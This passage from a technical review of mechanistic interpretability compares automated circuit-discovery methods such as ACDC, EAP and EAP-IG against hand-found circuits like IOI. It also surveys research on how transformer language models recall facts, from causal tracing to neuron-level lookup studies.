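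On IOI, Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 50 sentences from one template. In eight minutes, it returned a circuit with nine heads, which were together sufficient for the task and all in the published circuit. It missed the published circuit's other 17 heads, including both negative name movers. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about whether the nine include previous-token heads. A run with a lower threshold kept 443 edges and found the previous-token and negative heads, but it also kept heads that are not in the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

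On greater-than, one ACDC run kept 68 edges, all of them among the 262 in Conmy and colleagues' version of the hand-found circuit, and covered all five of the circuit's component types. In both showcase runs, ACDC kept only edges that belong to the reference circuit but left out most of that circuit.

### Scoring methods against hand-found circuits

A single run tests a method at only one threshold, so Conmy and colleagues used ROC curves to cover many. At each threshold, they calculated what share of the reference circuit's edges the method found and what share of all other edges it wrongly included. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for guessing. They tested ACDC on IOI, greater-than and the Python docstring completion task, which uses a small four-layer model.

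| Task | KL divergence, resampling | Task's own score, resampling | KL divergence, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

The greater-than run with 68 correct edges used the task's own score, and the AUC for that setting was 0.461. ACDC can therefore do well at one threshold and poorly at others. The AUC may understate ACDC's performance, because Conmy and colleagues drew the curves pessimistically between the points they measured.

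Conmy and colleagues adapted an older pruning method into something close to attribution patching on whole components. With the logit difference as the metric, it had an AUC of 0.836 on IOI, well above ACDC's 0.589. Syed and colleagues then compared EAP with ACDC on the same three tasks. EAP had the highest AUC on two, and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. On IOI, only six edges outside the reference circuit had an absolute EAP score above 0.25. On the docstring task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges gave better results than EAP alone.

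### Recovery is not faithfulness

A circuit can contain most of the right heads and still fail to do the task because it is missing one edge. Hanna and colleagues found that the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block is often crucial. They therefore compared the methods by the faithfulness of their circuits in GPT-2 small.

On IOI, circuits built from activation patching scores quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8. Circuits from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6, even with 2,000 edges (6% of the graph). EAP and EAP-IG both estimate activation patching scores, so much of this gap probably comes from estimation error.

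Patching had a lead only when it used the logit difference as its metric, not KL divergence. ACDC, by contrast, recovered the IOI circuit far better with KL divergence than with the logit difference. The results may differ partly because Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness on IOI by logit difference, which favours a search that uses the same metric.

On greater-than, activation patching had no clear lead. EAP-IG beat EAP by about 0.1 at small circuit sizes, compared with at least 0.2 on the capital–country task. IOI is the standard example of successful circuit discovery, but it is relatively hard for gradient-based methods, since EAP-IG fell further behind patching on it than on any of the other five tasks in the study.

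### Why these tasks suit patching

Researchers chose these tasks deliberately. *Interpretability in the Wild* lists among its reasons for choosing IOI that the task "admits an interpretable algorithm". The IOI prompts come from fixed templates filled with single-token names, places and objects. Within a template, the second mention of the subject always falls at the same position, so averaging a head's output there combines values from tokens with the same role. Greater-than needed more adjustment. Hanna, Liu and Variengien left out common years such as 1700 because GPT-2's tokenizer keeps each of them as one token.

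Another advantage of algorithmic tasks is that changing one token can remove the information the rule depends on and little else. If the second "John" becomes a third name, the repetition disappears but the grammar stays the same. By contrast, replacing "Tirana" with "Brasilia" also changes the continent, the language and whatever else the model associates with each city.

The rule also stays the same from prompt to prompt. Every IOI sentence requires the same three steps, so the same heads should matter each time, and averaging over sentences makes them easier to distinguish from noise. At least one attention head has to carry the name or the start year to the end of the sentence, which creates a bottleneck that patching can detect. Researchers can then check which word the head attends to and whether its output favours that word.

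Patching seems to work when the same few components produce most of the behavior on every prompt. This is often the case when the answer is in the prompt. But in the greater-than task, the prompt does not give the order of the numbers, and patching still found the comparison because four MLP blocks at one position compute most of it.

### Are the reference circuits correct?

Researchers also used patching to find the reference circuits by hand, and Conmy and colleagues corrupted their IOI prompts with the same three-name sentences that *Interpretability in the Wild* used. A high recovery score might therefore mean only that automated patching matches manual patching, including its mistakes. A method also scores lower if it finds a real component that the reference circuit lacks, which may have happened with heads 9.2 and 11.11.

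The reference circuits are also less exact than an edge-by-edge comparison implies. To list the edges for IOI, Conmy and colleagues took each pair of linked head classes, connected every head in one to every head in the other, and added all the connections with MLP blocks. This produced 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually. They acknowledge that their "ground truth" is not fully reliable.

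The docstring circuit is a particularly weak reference. Run on its own, the 37-edge version has a mean logit difference of −1.6, so on average it favours a wrong variable name. The full model scores 0.48, and a 258-edge circuit that ACDC found scores 0.58. ACDC's best AUC, 0.982, therefore measures how well it recovers a circuit that cannot do the task.

The circularity objection is weaker for individual IOI heads, because the researchers also tested the behavior of many of them using methods other than patching. When they applied a name mover's weights to a name, that name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. On sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more strongly than any other head in the model.

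The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, repeating the other name should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of John left it at 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. These checks also apply only to heads already in the circuit, so they provide little evidence about what it leaves out.

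### Models with built-in circuits

Researchers can test the methods on models whose circuits they built themselves. The tool Tracr makes such models by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two Tracr circuits. It recovered both perfectly with zero ablation, but with resampling its AUC fell to 0.679 on one and 0.200 on the other. Most weights in a Tracr model are zero, so success on these models may not carry over to trained ones.

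Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits while keeping their weights more natural. One implements a simplified IOI circuit, and the other 85 run short programs. For each model, the researchers chose which components should perform each step of the algorithm. Training then combined three requirements:

- The model must give the right answer.
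- Patching a component inside the intended circuit must change the output in the same way as patching the matching step of the algorithm.
- Patching a component outside the circuit must leave the output unchanged.

The last requirement was new. Without it, a model could pass the other two while unassigned components did part of the work.

On the 16 models in the main evaluation, ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, while plain EAP did poorly, even though it had beaten ACDC on most of the hand-found circuits. Gupta and colleagues noticed very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until they met the patching requirements perfectly. EAP's poor result may therefore reflect this training more than a general weakness. The advantage of EAP-IG over EAP is better supported, since Hanna and colleagues also found it on several tasks in GPT-2 small.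 The apparent tie between EAP-IG and ACDC is less certain, because a test on 16 models could miss a modest difference.

Even a built-in circuit depends on the form of ablation. The training used resampling, and components outside the circuits also had no effect under mean ablation, but some did under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a method that fails on these simple models will also fail on large ones, but EAP's problem with small gradients makes this doubtful. Success is also limited evidence about large models, because each of these small ones runs a single algorithm. The benchmark answers the circularity objection for algorithmic tasks but does not test factual recall.

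### IOI as a test in 2026

Researchers still rely on IOI. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies why GPT-2 small gets some IOI prompts wrong, uses the task because its answers are single tokens, its template is easy to vary, and a published circuit is available for comparison.

*S3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a new search method on IOI and on predicting the last letter of an acronym. The method learns the probability that each attention head or MLP neuron is unimportant, passes information along or transforms it. Training alternates between choosing the important components and assigning them roles based on how much each one changes the similarities between tokens.

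Removing the circuit that S3martCirc found lowered GPT-2's IOI accuracy by 96%, compared with 71% for the circuit from activation patching and 13% for the one from attribution patching. The comparison is uneven because S3martCirc's circuit had 76 components on average, while the other two had 39 and 48. It also tests whether the model needs the circuit, not whether the circuit can do the task alone. Attribution patching with integrated gradients lowered accuracy by only 0.2%, hardly more than removing random components. This seems inconsistent with the 0.6 faithfulness that Hanna and colleagues measured, but they scored edges between whole components, and the use of single neurons in this comparison may account for some of the difference.

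The gains are smaller when methods are tested on recovering known circuits. On IOI, S3martCirc recovered about as much of the published circuit as activation patching did. On the acronym task, it found four of the eight heads in the circuit previously identified by hand.

The IOI circuit's fame also makes it harder to evaluate AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's name movers and S-inhibition heads and correctly lists 5.8 and 6.9 as induction heads. GPT-5 cites earlier publications and tutorials for the head numbers, and wrongly credits the original work to Anthropic. An agent built on such a model could reproduce much of the circuit from memory, so success on IOI would not show that it can find an unpublished circuit.

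## How language models recall facts

Targeted experiments on factual recall support the same general outline. MLP blocks in the early and middle layers add information about the subject at its last token, and attention heads in later layers carry the answer to the end of the prompt. The experiments differ on how much each part contributes, and how the MLP blocks look up a fact remains largely unknown. Researchers have no reference circuit for factual recall as detailed as the one for indirect object identification (IOI), but a circuit found by an automated method should at least be consistent with this outline.

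### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising that needs no second prompt, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They corrupt a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" by adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer identify the subject. They then restore the hidden state at one token and one layer to its clean value and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

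Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls correctly. Adding noise to the subject's token embeddings cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points. This strong effect at the subject was new. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there.

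The researchers then restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention layers separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. The researchers then repeated the state restorations while keeping the subject's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring one in a higher layer still worked. The early states therefore matter mainly as input to the middle MLP blocks.

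The ten-layer window covers a fifth of the model, so causal tracing does not identify a single block. The window also suggests that a circuit search denoising one MLP block at a time could give every block a negligible score, even though the blocks matter together.

The averages also hide that the most important location varies between facts. When the best ten consecutive MLP layers were chosen for each prompt, they restored the probability to 23.6% on average, close to the clean 27.0%. The best fixed location across all prompts restored it to only 15.0%. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", not "Player". Its answer for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters does not depend on "Electric". In both cases, the first word may be enough to identify the company.

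Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP blocks act as a key–value memory, in which a vector that identifies the subject retrieves stored information about it. They also proposed that any of these blocks could store any fact, and tested this by editing the weights of one block. Other researchers have since questioned whether the edits show where facts are stored, and the traces depend on the kind of corruption used. Meng and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, the technique that EAP-IG uses to score edges. It did not reveal the same large-scale pattern, though they did not use it to score edges.

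### Enrichment, relation and extraction

Restoring a state can show that it carries the fact, but not how the fact gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. Information moves between positions only through attention, so in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set chosen attention weights to zero in a window of layers. This stopped the last position from attending to the subject, or to the words that express the relation. They did this for about 1,200 queries that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and for a similar number in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

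Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35–45%, and the damage came in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject. The order was the same whether the sentence put the subject or the relation first. From this and further tests, Geva and colleagues described recall in three steps:

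1. **Enrichment.** The early MLP blocks add many attributes of the subject at its last token.
2. **Relation.** Attention carries information about the relation to the last position.
3. **Extraction.** Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick the right attribute from the enriched subject.

To check the first step, the researchers converted the state at the subject's last token into scores for the whole vocabulary. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a typical subject were distinctive words from Wikipedia passages about it. Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. The conversion is only approximate in early layers, but the difference between the two reductions is large.

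To study extraction, researchers checked whether the token most favoured by a layer's attention output at the last position matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, this happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of queries, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. These figures overlap because both kinds of output can favour the answer on the same query. When the last position could not attend to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%. In the successful cases, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject, so extraction involves more than copying the most prominent attribute.

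Attention heads may store some factual knowledge. In 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's extraction events, and 39.3% of GPT-J's, the weights of at least one head mapped a token in the subject's name to the answer. GPT-2 XL had 150 heads with such mappings, mostly in its upper layers. This complicates the view that MLP blocks store facts and attention only moves them. Heads that a circuit search identifies as important on a factual prompt may help store the fact.

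### An answer built by addition

Geva and colleagues counted a layer only if its output ranked the right answer first. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) also measured smaller contributions, and found that several components can together produce the right answer even when none would produce it alone.

They used direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each component adds directly to each token's logit. Chughtai and colleagues went further and split each head's contribution by the tokens it reads from. They mostly studied Pythia-2.8B, on 106 prompts covering ten relations, and found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

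- **Subject heads** get at least ten times as much of their effect on the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They add facts about the subject whatever the question is. For example, they raise "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- **Relation heads** have the opposite ratio. They raise many answers of the right kind, such as a whole range of countries, without favouring the correct one.
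- **Mixed heads** read substantially from both, and tend to favour the correct answer.
- **MLP blocks** at the last position also raise many answers of the right kind.

Here is how these might combine for "The Colosseum is in the country of", with invented numbers:

| Component type | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
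| Mixed heads | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| MLP blocks | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Total | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The subject heads favour Rome, while the relation heads and MLP blocks favour Spain. Italy scores highest by a wide margin because it is both an attribute of the Colosseum and a country. Without the relation heads and MLP blocks, Rome would score highest, by 4.0 to 3.8.

Measurements from the real model show the same effect on a smaller scale. On this prompt, head L26H8 adds 1.21 to the logit of "Rome" and 1.07 to that of "Italy", so by itself it would give the wrong answer. Head L23H22 adds 0.94 to "Rome" and 1.26 to "Italy". Together they add 2.33 to "Italy" and 2.14 to "Rome", which puts Italy ahead. The full model also ranks Italy first, but both kinds of wrong answer are close behind, with Albania second and Rome third.

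Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%, excluding several components that lowered the logit. More than half therefore came from relation heads and MLP blocks, which mostly do not distinguish the right answer from other answers of the same kind.

A standard circuit search would largely miss that half. In the table, the logit difference between Italy and Spain is 2.7, and the relation heads and MLP blocks each contribute −0.2 to it. A search using this metric would discard them, although the model would answer "Rome" without them. Changing the metric would not help if both prompts ask for a country, because patching traces only the differences between the prompts. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the five leading relation heads from one athlete's prompt to another's, performance did not fall on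 average.

How much each type of head contributes varies by relation. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the model's loss by 17% on questions about sports and by 250% on questions about which country a landmark is in. For relation heads, the increase ranged from 11% on nutrients to 710% on countries.

The additive account also differs from Geva and colleagues' account on the third step. In their version, the heads use the relation to select which attribute to extract. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that attended more to the subject when the question was about the attribute they extract, all related to countries. On their account, most of the selection happens when the contributions are added together. The attention-blocking results fit either version, since blocking attention to the relation words would also remove what the relation heads contribute.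 The timing fits both too, as the three leading relation heads in Pythia-2.8B are in layers 13, 14 and 18, and the three leading subject heads are in layers 17, 17 and 21.

The dataset is small, and its short prompts have common, clear-cut answers. Chughtai and colleagues also call the boundary around mixed heads fuzzy. The types may change with scale. In Pythia-6.9B, one relation head favoured the correct sport even though it read only from the relation words. The preference disappeared when the researchers stopped those words from attending to the athlete's name. The head had been picking up information about the athlete that had already moved to the word "sport".

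### The sports of 1,500 athletes

These studies describe what the MLP blocks at the subject produce, but not how they produce it. In the post series *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain at the level of neurons how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football, and included only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%.

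A name such as Michael Jordan usually spans several tokens, and neither the first name nor the surname identifies the person on its own. To recognize the person, the model needs a nonlinear step that responds to the combination, like a logical AND. Adding up a separate score for each part would not be enough. Suppose the model gave "Michael", "Jordan", "Tim" and "Duncan" each a basketball score and added the two scores in a name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would then have the same combined total as Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so if both real players scored above some threshold, at least one of the invented names would too.

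The researchers found three stages:

1. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 gather the parts of the name at its last token.
2. MLP blocks 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
3. A few heads in later layers, above all L16H20, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

The Google DeepMind team found the heads in the third stage by patching each head's direct contribution to the logits with the value from an athlete in a different sport. Head L16H20 affected the logits both directly and through several other important heads that use its output. The team then built a classifier from that head's weights, without any training, and used it in place of everything from layer 16 onwards. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%, compared with 33% for guessing. The classifier was still right about 90% of the time when applied after layer 6. It also worked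 fairly well when the input was only the athlete's name, so the lookup does not depend on a question about sport.

Next, the team mean-ablated all attention from layer 2 onwards, which left only MLP blocks to do the lookup. Stopping at layer 6 gave 85% accuracy, and including more layers raised it to 94%, though resampling ablation might give different figures. For athletes with two-token names, the team could also simplify the input to these blocks to a sum of one vector per token, with a modest further loss of accuracy.

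### Why the lookup stayed unreadable

Blocks 2 to 6 contain about 50,000 neurons. Google DeepMind tested two hypotheses about how these neurons work. The simpler one was that each neuron detects a small set of full names directly from their parts and outputs every fact the model has stored about those people. Each athlete's name would activate many neurons, whose outputs would reinforce each other only on the right facts.

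If so, the MLP blocks should not depend on one another's outputs, but performance dropped when the team cut the connections between them. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact mostly did not matter for another. The only pair with a moderate correlation was his draft year and the year of an Olympics he played in. In a third test, the team examined the neurons that feed into L16H20. Typically, only about 23% of the effect of combining the two names came from those neurons' own activation functions, so earlier neurons had produced much of the effect.

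The second hypothesis was that the first few blocks scramble each name into a vector unlike that of any other name, and later blocks match that vector to a sport. This would explain why the model needs several layers, and the blocks did break up the additive structure of the names. But the hypothesis also implies that the sport can't be read until the scrambling is over, and a trained classifier was already about 50% accurate before block 2, which is better than chance. Its accuracy then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A weaker version of the hypothesis could still be true, though the team found it very hard to test.

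One neuron, L5N6045 in layer 5, did have a partly interpretable role. It was more active for baseball players and distinguished them from the others with an AUC of 0.89. Mean-ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", so "baseball neuron" is an incomplete description.

In a more philosophical post, Google DeepMind argued that this failure should not be surprising. A circuit explanation divides a computation into meaningful intermediate steps. In IOI, "which name occurs twice" is a useful step for every prompt. Pure memorisation has no such steps, because nothing about one athlete's name helps to recall another athlete's sport. A neuron's output might be 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete, which makes it a column in a lookup table.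 The only complete explanation of the blocks would then be the full table of athletes and their sports.

The argument holds only to the extent that the task is pure memorisation. The 50% accuracy before block 2 means that parts of names give some clues, and the researchers accept that a model could use these as rules of thumb. A lookup table could also have an orderly design, even if its entries follow no rule. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) describes how to build an MLP that compares its input with a set of stored keys and returns a blend of the matching values, with almost all the weight on the right one. This shows that an MLP can store arbitrary facts in an organised way, but not that training produces this arrangement.

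Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLP blocks as a single unit and studying what they output and how later layers use it. In a later review of the project, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and said they had contributed to a move away from more ambitious forms of reverse engineering. A circuit discovery method could therefore correctly identify MLP blocks 2 to 6 as part of the sports circuit without explaining how they perform the lookup.

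### Newer models and facts that change

More recent work supports this outline but suggests that the enrichment step is less orderly. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can give the right answer. The search keeps the subject's vector unchanged across as many layers as possible and fills the skipped layers with values from a prompt about someone else. If the model still gives the right answer, it did not need the skipped layers.

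In their illustration, completing "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" requires layers 4 and 8 but not the layers between them. For most facts they studied, the set of necessary layers contained more than one layer, often with gaps, and ended in the early to middle layers of the model. This agrees with the Pythia result that the MLP blocks depend on one another's output, but fits less well with the suggestion by Meng and colleagues that the choice of middle layer is not especially important. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that worked.

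Popovič and Färber (2026) provide newer evidence on the relation step too, in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They trained linear classifiers to tell which of five relations, such as parent and child, a text expressed, using activations from just before the model produced the second name. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers that used each head's whole output were right about 90% of the time, compared with about 65% for classifiers limited to what the heads had read from the last token of the subject. This fits the finding that much of the information about the relation comes from other words in the prompt. It is weaker evidence than an intervention, because a classifier can pick up information that the model does not use.

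Some facts also depend on a date, such as who held an office in a given year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) identifies two routes for recalling such facts in four open-weight models. In one, the date changes the representation at the subject's last token, and attention heads then read from it. In the other, the last position reads the date directly, and MLP blocks there use it to raise the score of the answer that was right at the time. Most queries use both routes, in different proportions, and their contributions add up. The late MLP blocks have a more specific role in the second route than Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B, where they mostly raised the scores of all answers of the right kind.

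## What the methods find on factual prompts

Circuit searches on factual prompts give conflicting estimates of how much of a model is needed to recall a fact. In GPT-2 small, the estimates range from one or two attention heads to four-fifths of all components. Much of the conflict arises because the searches use different methods, count different things and score the results differently.

### Capitals, categories and verbs

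On the capital–country task, EAP's faithfulness was at least 0.2 lower than EAP-IG's at every circuit size that Hanna and colleagues tested in GPT-2 small, from 30 to 1,000 edges. The full model's logit difference is 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones, so a faithfulness gap of 0.2 is about 2.6 logits. Circuits built from true activation patching scores did not clearly beat EAP-IG's on this task, although they did by a large margin on IOI.

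EAP-IG outperformed EAP even though, across all edges, EAP's ranking agreed more closely with the ranking from true patching. EAP-IG's ranking agreed more closely on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most to whether a circuit works.

Hypernymy, or naming the category a thing belongs to, also requires stored knowledge. Given "diamonds, and other", the model should answer "gems" or "gemstones". The task is hard for GPT-2 small, so Hanna and colleagues kept only the 198 prompts on which it clearly preferred the right category. Even with 2,000 edges, EAP's circuit reached only about half of full faithfulness. EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness, but neither of the circuits from true patching did. The researchers are wary of this result because a circuit can also score well by leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely.

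EAP failed most completely on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to follow "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Its circuits had no faithfulness until they reached 1,000 edges. Many of the edges it chose came from heads that received no input from the rest of the circuit. The researchers prune such heads because all their input would be corrupted, and at 100 and 200 edges, pruning removed the whole circuit. EAP also missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which every other method ranked highly.

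EAP therefore fails badly on hypernymy, which needs stored knowledge, and on agreement, which mostly needs a rule. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG still did better wherever the methods differed, and hypernymy was still especially hard. EAP's total failure on agreement did not recur in these larger models, though the tests used only 100 examples per task and did not include true patching.

### What a faithfulness of 0.6 is worth

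Capital–country and hypernymy both require recalling a stored property of a word, so a model might use the same mechanism for both. To test this, Hanna and colleagues compared the smallest circuit for each task with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Of all the nodes in either circuit, 58% were in both. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital–country, but the capital–country circuit had only 0.2 on hypernymy. Two versions of the greater-than task had a similar node overlap, 64%, and each version's circuit worked well on the other.

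Shared nodes are weak evidence that two circuits work the same way, even within one task. The smallest EAP circuit to include 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of zero. Two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. The capital–country and hypernymy circuits did not share an unusual number of edges.

Hanna and colleagues attribute the difference between 0.61 and 0.2 to the hypernymy circuit's much larger size. The baselines may also explain part of the difference. The last column below, calculated from the full model's scores, gives the faithfulness of a circuit with no preference between the right and wrong answers.

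| Task | Score on clean prompts | Score on corrupted prompts | Faithfulness of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Hypernymy | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.25 |
| Greater-than | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.36 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.50 |
| Capital–country | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 |
| Gender bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 |

The hypernymy circuit scores 0.61 on capital–country, not far above a tie, and the capital–country circuit scores 0.2 on hypernymy, slightly below a tie. The 0.61 may be closer to a tie than it looks, because Hanna and colleagues divide these scores by the faithfulness of the task's own circuit. If that was 0.85, the undivided score is 0.52. Neither circuit clearly does the other's task. Still, a circuit needs some relevant components to reach a tie on capital–country, because everything outside it carries the wrong city, and an irrelevant circuit would leave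 the model answering "Brazil".

The table also shows that similar faithfulness scores can correspond to very different logit differences. In the gender bias task, the model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she", and the corrupted prompt replaces the nurse with a man. EAP and EAP-IG both passed 0.8 on this task, but that score corresponds to a logit difference barely above zero. On capital–country, a faithfulness of 0.85 requires a much larger logit difference, about 4.2.

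### Circuits that have to work alone

In these tests, the rest of the model keeps running on a corrupted prompt. A stricter test sets everything outside the circuit to zero. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, used zero ablation both to find circuits and to test them. They studied GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and TinyLLAMA (1.1 billion parameters). For each relation, such as a country's official language, they ran ACDC on facts the model already knew. ACDC dropped an edge if zeroing it barely lowered the log-probability of the right answer. The search for one relation's circuit took one to two days in GPT-2 medium.

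The resulting circuits in GPT-2 medium have between 92 and 573 edges. The full model has about 232,000, counted by the method that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 small, so the largest circuit has about 0.25% of them. Yao and colleagues describe the circuits as less than 10% of the graph, which greatly overstates their size.

Yao and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is among the model's ten most likely next tokens. For the four factual relations in their main comparison, the full model scores 1.00 on the facts used for the search, because the researchers chose facts it knew.

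| Relation | Edges | Circuit, search facts | Full model, test facts | Circuit, test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Across all 14 relations, which also cover word knowledge, common sense and social bias, the circuits averaged 0.73 on the search facts. On the test facts, random circuits of the same size scored zero, while the discovered circuits averaged 0.47, slightly above the full model's 0.44, and beat the full model on five relations. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components may have lowered the full model's scores.

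A less interesting possible explanation is the top-ten measure itself. A circuit that raises the names of common languages after "The official language of" will often have the right one in its top ten, even if it has no information about which country the prompt names. Relation heads do something like this in Pythia-2.8B. Removing components that favour words such as "a" and "the" would also free up places in the top ten.

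The full model's test scores of 0.00 and 0.16 are also hard to reconcile with a table in the appendix, which reports that GPT-2 medium has the right answer in its top ten for all 24 capitals and all 24 official languages in the dataset. The researchers may have used different prompts for the two counts, but until the difference is explained, the circuits' apparent improvement deserves little weight.

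The circuits' contents are more convincing, because they resemble what targeted experiments found. For "The official language of France is", head L14H7 attends to "France", and its output already favours "French". Head L14H13 attends to the words for the relation and raises "language". Both feed MLP block 17, after which "French" is the top token at the last position. Ablating a head that reads the subject raised the probability of "Italian", "English" and "Spanish", while ablating a relation head raised that of words such as "a" and "that". These roles are similar to those of the subject and relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues described.

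Geva and colleagues found that the right answer appears when late heads extract it. Yao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 it instead rises in rank gradually through the early and middle layers. In TinyLLAMA the rise is sharper, and fewer heads have a recognisable role.

### Learning which parts to keep

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) find circuits by training rather than by scoring edges with patching or attribution, which makes their method, DiscoGP, a useful comparison. DiscoGP attaches an on–off switch to every edge and weight in GPT-2 small and trains the switches together, with anything switched off contributing zero. Training rewards a circuit for giving the full model's answers, for leaving the rest of the model unable to give them, and for being small.

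The factual prompts, such as "The capital city of Canada is", cover 9,543 facts from 12 relations. The grammar prompts test agreement, as in "Many girls insulted themselves". Each attention head counts as four nodes, one each for its query, key, value and output.

| Task | Method | Edges kept | Nodes kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | ACDC | 2.45% | 28.8% | 51.6% |
| IOI | DiscoGP | 2.03% | 17.3% | 100% |
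| Grammar | ACDC | 3.02% | 28.3% | 85.2% |
| Grammar | DiscoGP | 2.98% | 16.9% | 98.0% |
| Facts | ACDC | 2.55% | 85.0% | 0.1% |
| Facts | DiscoGP | 2.09% | 80.8% | 98.5% |

ACDC's circuits scored 0.1% on facts in Yu and colleagues' tests, while Yao and colleagues report 0.73 for circuits from the same algorithm. ACDC's 51.6% on IOI was also no better than chance, since the model only has to choose between two names. For both tasks, ACDC chose edges by patching in values from other prompts, but Yu and colleagues then tested the circuits with zeros. Yao and colleagues used zeros for both search and testing, and they also accepted any answer in the top ten. The low score on facts therefore reflects the mismatch between search and test more than it reflects factual recall.

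DiscoGP's factual circuits support a two-stage account of recall, with retrieval in early MLP blocks and extraction by later heads. The circuits keep more weights in MLP blocks than in attention heads, especially in the lower layers. In the upper layers, most of the remaining edges run from MLP blocks to attention heads. The larger number of MLP weights is weaker evidence than it seems, because an MLP block in GPT-2 has twice as many weights as all the heads in its layer, but this difference in size does not explain the concentration in lower layers.

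### Memorised text and a 14-edge circuit

A model can also memorise whole passages of its training data. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, used EAP-IG to look for the circuits behind this memorisation in GPT-Neo-125M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small. They created two tasks by collecting 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model continued word for word for 50 tokens, then shortening each prompt until its continuation diverged from the memorised text.

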